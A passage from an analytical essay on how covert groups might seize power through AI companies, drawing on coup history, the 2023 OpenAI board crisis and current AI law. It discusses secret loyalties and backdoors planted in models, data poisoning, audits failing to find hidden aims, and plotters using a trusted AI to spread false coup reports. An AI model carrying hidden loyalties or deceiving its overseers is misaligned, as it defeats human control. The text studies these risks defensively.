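
Rival developers might prevent any one group from becoming too powerful. If several companies have equally good AI, a group at one of them can offer a government little that the others can't. 80,000 Hours lists several developments that could keep AI widely available. Automated research might speed up progress less than some expect, letting companies that fall behind catch up. Cheaper ways of building strong models could also bring in new competitors, and ordinary users would benefit from the competition.

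But competition between countries could remove this protection. In the Apex story, the government merges rival companies because it fears China. The people who most want a single project may sincerely want to beat a rival country, so a covert group wouldn't have to invent a justification for merging.

Others doubt that AI will spread through institutions quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that its effects will probably take decades, because organisations must change how they work before they can use it well. Factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electric power. Writers in Breakthrough Journal similarly contrast the way technologies spread in real life with the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets". Slow adoption would make it hard for a small group to control an army through AI any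 time soon.

Slow adoption of AI offers less protection inside the companies that make it, because they have adopted it very quickly. Slow adoption elsewhere could even help a covert group inside one of these companies. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects a small number of organisations to have far larger AI workforces than everyone else, partly because of such delays. Regulators, courts and newspapers that were slow to adopt AI would then have to investigate companies that use far more of it than they do.

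A group's members may also betray one another, as Svolik's theory of distrustful allies predicts. But betrayal need not return power to the official leaders. The members of Syria's Military Committee plotted against each other for seven years, which led to one of them, Hafez al-Assad, ruling for thirty. The official leaders benefit from a quarrel only if they still have enough power to take advantage of it. Otherwise, a group of 20 may shrink to one person, which would still count towards the 23%.

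### When fear of a hidden group helps someone take power

Warnings about hidden power can also help people who want to seize it. In Turkey, the search for a deep state became the pretext for the fabricated Ergenekon case. When Chun's men arrested South Korea's army chief in 1979, they claimed to be investigating a murder plot. A president who wanted direct control of an AI company could likewise claim that disloyal employees had captured it, and might win support from people who sincerely feared this.

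If the estimates are roughly right, the president is the more dangerous party, so moving control from company leaders to a head of government could lower the smaller risk while raising the larger one. Company leaders, on the other hand, could argue that they must keep the best AI to themselves in case a tyrant gets hold of it. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar lists the danger of backfiring among the main arguments against working on the problem. Partly for this reason, Hadshar advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

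Officials still shouldn't ignore hidden groups. Hanahoe was real, and South Korea was safer after Kim Young-sam removed its members from their commands. He had been elected, used powers his office already had, and left the later criminal cases to the courts. The Ergenekon prosecutors also claimed to be breaking up a secret network, but many people went to prison before the courts rejected the evidence.

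## What lets people in formal office keep or regain control?

Presidents Kim Young-sam and Delvalle both had the legal power to dismiss military commanders. Hanahoe's commanders left their posts when Kim dismissed them, but Delvalle lost his own office within hours of dismissing Noriega. The results differed largely because the officers who heard each order had different expectations about what everyone else would do.

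### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination games, drawing on about 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in them, mostly in Ghana. He rejects other writers' views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers.

Most of the officers Singh met in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. They didn't want to be on the losing side or waste their soldiers' lives. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh adds that officers dread starting a civil war, as Spanish officers did in 1936 when their coup neither succeeded nor collapsed. Some officers told him they had backed the side that seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other.

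An example with invented numbers shows how a rumour can bring down a president whom every colonel prefers to the plotters. Each colonel values winning with the president at 10, winning with the plotters at 6, and losing with either at 0. No single regiment is large enough to decide the outcome. If *p* is the chance that the president wins, loyalty is worth 10*p* to a colonel and joining the plotters is worth 6(1 − *p*), so loyalty is the better choice only if *p* is above 37.5%. If every colonel thinks the president has a 40% chance, they all stay loyal. If a rumour that he will lose lowers their estimate to 35%, they all switch, which causes him to lose.

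Plotters often seize a radio station to spread rumours that soldiers are joining their side, but people in office can spread such rumours too. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union had the support of the top officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament.

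Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. An attempt succeeded if it displaced the government for at least a week, according to the definition quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016). Attempts by junior officers and ordinary soldiers succeeded least often.

A later dataset shows how much a plotter's position matters. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) divides coup leaders into "elite officers", who already belonged to the political leadership, and "combat officers", who didn't. The number of successes in each group can be calculated from the paper's totals and success rates.

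| Who led the attempt, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

A plotter's military rank doesn't always match his place in the government. At least 49 of the combat officers' attempts involved a general, and at least 40 of the elite officers' attempts didn't. Nasser was outside the government when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952, although a general supported him. When he moved against that general in 1954, he was still a colonel but sat on the ruling council.

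Other officers are used to taking orders from insiders, so they find it easier to believe an insider will win. But insiders may also command more troops or choose better moments, and the success rates don't show how much each advantage matters. The datasets also leave out plots that never became open attempts, so they wouldn't include a group that quietly captured an office and left its holder in place.

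Critics think Singh underrates loyalty in *Seizing Power*. Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Its leaders created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but the coup failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

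Orbach's best counterexample to Singh comes from Japan, where the emperor reigned but seldom took part in government. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several leaders. The army's senior generals were divided, and for a few hours the rebels' supporters among them prevailed. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if the generals did not act. The revolt collapsed within days. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows.

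The Japanese case also fits Singh's theory fairly well. Officers who thought the emperor was divine knew that their colleagues thought so too, so they could predict what those colleagues would do once he had spoken. Loyalty to an office helps the person who holds it because loyal people obey, and because everyone else can then predict which side will probably win.

### The king who dismissed Mussolini

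King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy regained power from his prime minister, Benito Mussolini, after letting him use it for two decades. In October 1922 the king refused to sign a decree of martial law that might have stopped the Fascists' march on Rome, and he appointed Mussolini prime minister. Mussolini turned the government into a dictatorship, and in 1940 he took over wartime command of the armed forces. He ruled openly, so this was not covert control, but the king's office had become nominal on most matters. The king still kept his title, the officers' oath of loyalty and the constitutional power to dismiss a prime minister.

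By the summer of 1943 Italy was losing the war. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July and bombed Rome on 19 July. The king and a few generals were already discussing how to arrest Mussolini. On the night of 24 July the Fascist Grand Council, the party's highest body, met for the first time since 1939. Nineteen members voted for a motion asking the king to take back his constitutional powers, including command of the armed forces.

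Mussolini seems to have regarded the vote as advice he could ignore. The next afternoon he went to see the king, who told him that Marshal Pietro Badoglio was now prime minister. Military police arrested Mussolini as he left and drove him away in an ambulance. The radio announced the change that night. The Fascists had their own militia, including an armoured division near Rome, but the militia didn't fight, and its commander accepted his replacement.

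The king had no more legal power in 1943 than in 1922 or 1940. This time, however, he had arranged for particular people to carry out his order and had kept it secret from Mussolini. The public learned of it only after Mussolini was in custody. The Grand Council's vote had also shown every Fascist official that the party's own leaders were abandoning Mussolini, so an officer who still admired him had little reason to think that others would fight for him.

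Six weeks later the same king failed badly. On 8 September the Allies and Badoglio announced that Italy had agreed to an armistice, and the king and Badoglio fled Rome early the next morning. They left the army without clear orders about whether to fight the Germans, who had troops all over Italy. German units disarmed hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers within days. Most Italian officers still recognised the king, but they didn't know what he wanted or whether other garrisons would resist. German paratroopers freed Mussolini on 12 September, and he became head of a state in northern Italy that depended on the German army.

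### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had formal authority over the company in November 2023 because it governed the non-profit that controlled the business. Its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned the same day.

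The board named one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the dismissal moments before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

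Nobody seriously argued that the OpenAI board's vote to remove Sam Altman in 2023 was invalid, but the board had prepared little beyond a resolution and a short public statement. When Italy's king dismissed Mussolini in 1943, he had generals, police and a replacement ready. OpenAI's employees received almost no explanation, and they could watch their colleagues' names appear on the letter threatening to quit. Employees who privately agreed with the board risked being left in a company of a few dozen people. They also stood to lose money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

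WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had dismissed Altman after a breakdown of trust, and that his conduct did not require dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

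In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and confirmed that, before Altman's dismissal, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the independent directors because he feared what Altman would do if he found out. Much of the evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, who became the first interim chief executive. Sutskever also said that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

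These accounts come from participants in the dispute, and the firm that reviewed it did not think the evidence required Altman's removal. If Toner is right, the directors depended for information on the man they were supposed to oversee, as the invented company's board does. But Altman's supporters acted openly, signing their names and posting on social media, while the directors had planned in secret. The crisis shows that formal authority gives leaders little control when the people who do an organisation's work can all leave together.

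A threat by 700 employees to resign would matter much less in a company where AI systems did most of the work. The board could dismiss the chief executive without fearing the loss of its staff, but the chief executive could also dismiss employees who objected to an order. If the board and the chief executive were in conflict, the result would depend on whom the AI systems obeyed.

### How an AI system recognises an office

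An order from a board affects an AI system only if the person giving it has an account that can instruct the system, change it or switch it off. The model must also have been trained to prioritize instructions from that source over instructions from others. If the board resolves to remove someone's access, a person with administrator rights still has to cancel the password, and in the invented company two of the six have those rights.

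Developers already train models to give some people's instructions priority over others'. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its behaviour specification, ranks the company's most basic rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to tying authority to an office, because it gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes rather than to any individual when instructions conflict on questions of safety. It also tells Claude to stop helping and become passive if somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation.

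A rule of this kind could frustrate a covert group, but it is hard to apply. A model's only information about the board's decisions comes from its training, its instructions and the files it can read, and the six could supply all three. A message that the board has dismissed the head of training might be genuine, or forged by someone who wants the model to stop working. A company could reduce the problem by giving the board its own secure account and having several people confirm important orders.

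Training also removes the kind of contest that Singh describes, because copies of one model don't need to guess what the other copies will do. This helps the official leaders if developers have trained the model to recognise the authority of their offices. If not, the leaders can't expect it to change sides later. The men who arrested Mussolini had served his government for years and changed sides when it was failing, but a model's loyalties would stay much the same until somebody retrained it.

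AI could also influence a contest among human officers long before it replaces any of them. Davidson and colleagues imagine armed forces in which most officers use the same AI for strategic advice because it is the best available. A few plotters take control of it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. This would have the same effect as the rumour that turned every regiment in the example of the colonels. The officers could still telephone one another, and Erdoğan's message in 2016 shows how hard it is for plotters to silence everyone else. But the plotters' message would reach the officers first, from a source they all already trusted.

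To dismiss the six safely, the invented board would need an employee outside the group who can close their accounts, a copy of the model from before the six changed it, and staff who can run that copy. It should tell all the other employees about the dismissals and the reasons at the same time, so that nobody has to guess whether colleagues will cooperate. A board could test much of this by ordering the company to withdraw a model for a day and seeing who carries out the order. The test would interrupt service for a day, but it would be better to discover a problem then than during a real emergency.

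### Which safeguards bind the people at the top?

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they think safeguards are still worth having. A leader would need other people's consent to remove some of them, and many people who would take an easy opportunity for power might never work to create one. A safeguard that puts little burden on the company is also harder to abolish, because nobody will believe it is holding the company back.

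| Safeguard | Does it bind the people at the top? | Who could remove it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people approve each change to a model | Only if some approvers don't depend on them | Executives, unless a law or contract requires it | Slower work |
| Records that leaders can't alter | Yes, if an outsider keeps a copy | Executives could stop making new records | Storage, and less privacy for staff |
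| A behaviour specification that refuses seizures of power | Yes, when they use a model trained to follow it | Whoever controls training | Refusals of legitimate requests |
| Audits with access to training data | Yes, if somebody else appoints the auditor | Executives, while audits are voluntary | Money and a risk to trade secrets |
| Outside evaluators who work inside the company | Partly | Executives, while the arrangement is voluntary | Possible leaks and delays |
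| Several AI suppliers for government | A supplier's leaders more than a head of government | The government, especially in an emergency | Duplicate contracts and some weaker models |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Legislators | Some mistaken reports |

#### Approvals and records

Requiring two signatures does little if the person who wants a change can choose who signs. Suppose 40 employees are qualified to approve a change, and four of them secretly belong to the requester's group. If the requester chooses the two approvers, both can be from the group. If a computer chooses them at random, the chance that both belong to the group is 4/40 × 3/39, or about 0.8%. A group that made 100 requests might still get two of its own members on one of them, but an honest person would have examined almost all of the others.

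The software also has to enforce the rule, so that a change can't take effect without the approvals. xAI had a review process, but somebody bypassed it to alter Grok's prompt. Executives are the hardest people to bind this way, since the approvers usually work for them. Davidson and colleagues want companies to design security that holds even against senior executives. A director or an outside body could be one of the required approvers for the most important changes.

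Records help a board find out what happened. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can tamper with, strict access controls, and programmes to detect employees who misuse their positions. They consider all of these underdeveloped at AI companies and doubt that market pressure alone will fix this. An outsider should keep a copy of the logs, because the people whose actions are logged may otherwise control the only copy. An executive could still order staff to stop recording, but the gap would be visible and somebody would have to explain it.

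Complete records would also let managers watch everything their employees do. Dean Ball suggests a narrower rule for AI in general. When an AI system takes an important action that affects other people's safety or property, the action should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but people should remain free to use AI anonymously in many other settings. Training a new model would surely count as important, so a company could keep permanent records of training without storing every question an employee asks a chatbot.

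#### Refusals written into the specification

Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". OpenAI's *Model Spec* is less specific about seizures of power. It says that people should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes".

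Rules like these restore some of the protection that the public loses when rulers no longer depend on people who can refuse orders. The rules apply to a chief executive as much as to a customer, but the chief executive may use a different model. Anthropic says its constitution covers its main, generally available models, and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Researchers also use helpful-only models, which don't refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader might first think of a coup because such a model's output presented it as the best way to achieve his aims.

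Some researchers propose training models to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone get round a developer's security or give another model a secret loyalty. The second rule is fairly easy to apply, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to do these things outside controlled research. The first is harder to apply when, for example, a president asks a model to draft an emergency decree that only half the country's lawyers think is legal. Refusing may obstruct an elected government during a real emergency, but agreeing may help to end elections. The researchers say they are very uncertain which rules would work best.

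#### Audits and resident evaluators

An auditor who can only talk to a model is unlikely to find a hidden aim, as the auditing game showed. Access to the training data helps, but a quick look at a sample may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which as few as 250 harmful documents planted a backdoor in models of several sizes. They want companies to record where all their training data came from, so that an auditor could compare the record with the data actually used to train the model.

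The auditor also has to report to someone outside the hidden group. If the head of testing appoints the auditor and receives the report, the board will learn nothing new. A committee of directors could instead appoint the auditor and meet them without executives present. Companies will reasonably object that auditors might leak secrets worth billions of dollars, which is a reason to limit how many auditors there are and where they can work.

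In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A resident evaluator could notice things a visitor would miss, such as a team that suddenly stops discussing its work. But people who work beside the same colleagues for years may become reluctant to accuse them, and executives can withdraw their promises. The evaluators would be harder to remove if they had a contract with a regulator and a right to publish their concerns.

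#### Several suppliers and protected witnesses

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments use AI from several independent developers to design military systems, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model doesn't spread to every system. They also want to divide command of the systems, so that no single person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, and the most dangerous might need approval from more than one.

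Using several AI suppliers costs more than choosing the best one, and armed forces will worry about slow decisions in a war. It also provides little protection against a head of government who chooses all the suppliers. Contracts may help a little, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can still threaten to cancel the contract, buy from a company with weaker terms, or pass a law.

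Whistleblower protection is inexpensive, and executives can't repeal it. It also helps employees coordinate, since one who sees a colleague report wrongdoing and keep her job will be more willing to report it too. But automation is reducing the number of employees who could notice wrongdoing.

### What the law reaches

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts on AI, some passed and some only proposed. Most applied to a company that "deploys" a system. The researchers found that in most cases a court could read "deploys" to include use inside the company, and a few texts explicitly covered such use. Since then, American states have begun to cover internal use in their laws.

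| Text | Status | Internal deployment | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covers it explicitly | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Unclear for models used only inside a company | Partly, mainly through a voluntary code |
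| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Depends on how companies carry it out | Same |

California's law places its strictest requirements on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. The six would clearly be breaking the company's published rules, and the company might be breaking the law if it didn't follow those rules.

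The same law is less effective against a chief executive, because changes they approve through the normal process are authorised, whatever the purpose. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A group that quietly took control of a company or a ministry might cause no such harm. Fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

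SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. The main protection covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. In the invented company, most of these employees would work for the head of testing, who belongs to the group. An engineer on another team who noticed strange training data might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

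New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests that its duties for general-purpose models need not cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a classified project.

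The White House accord is legally the weakest of these texts, because nobody can enforce it in court and any signatory can stop complying. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If companies set up these committees, their value will depend on whether the directors can question engineers and auditors without going through the executives.
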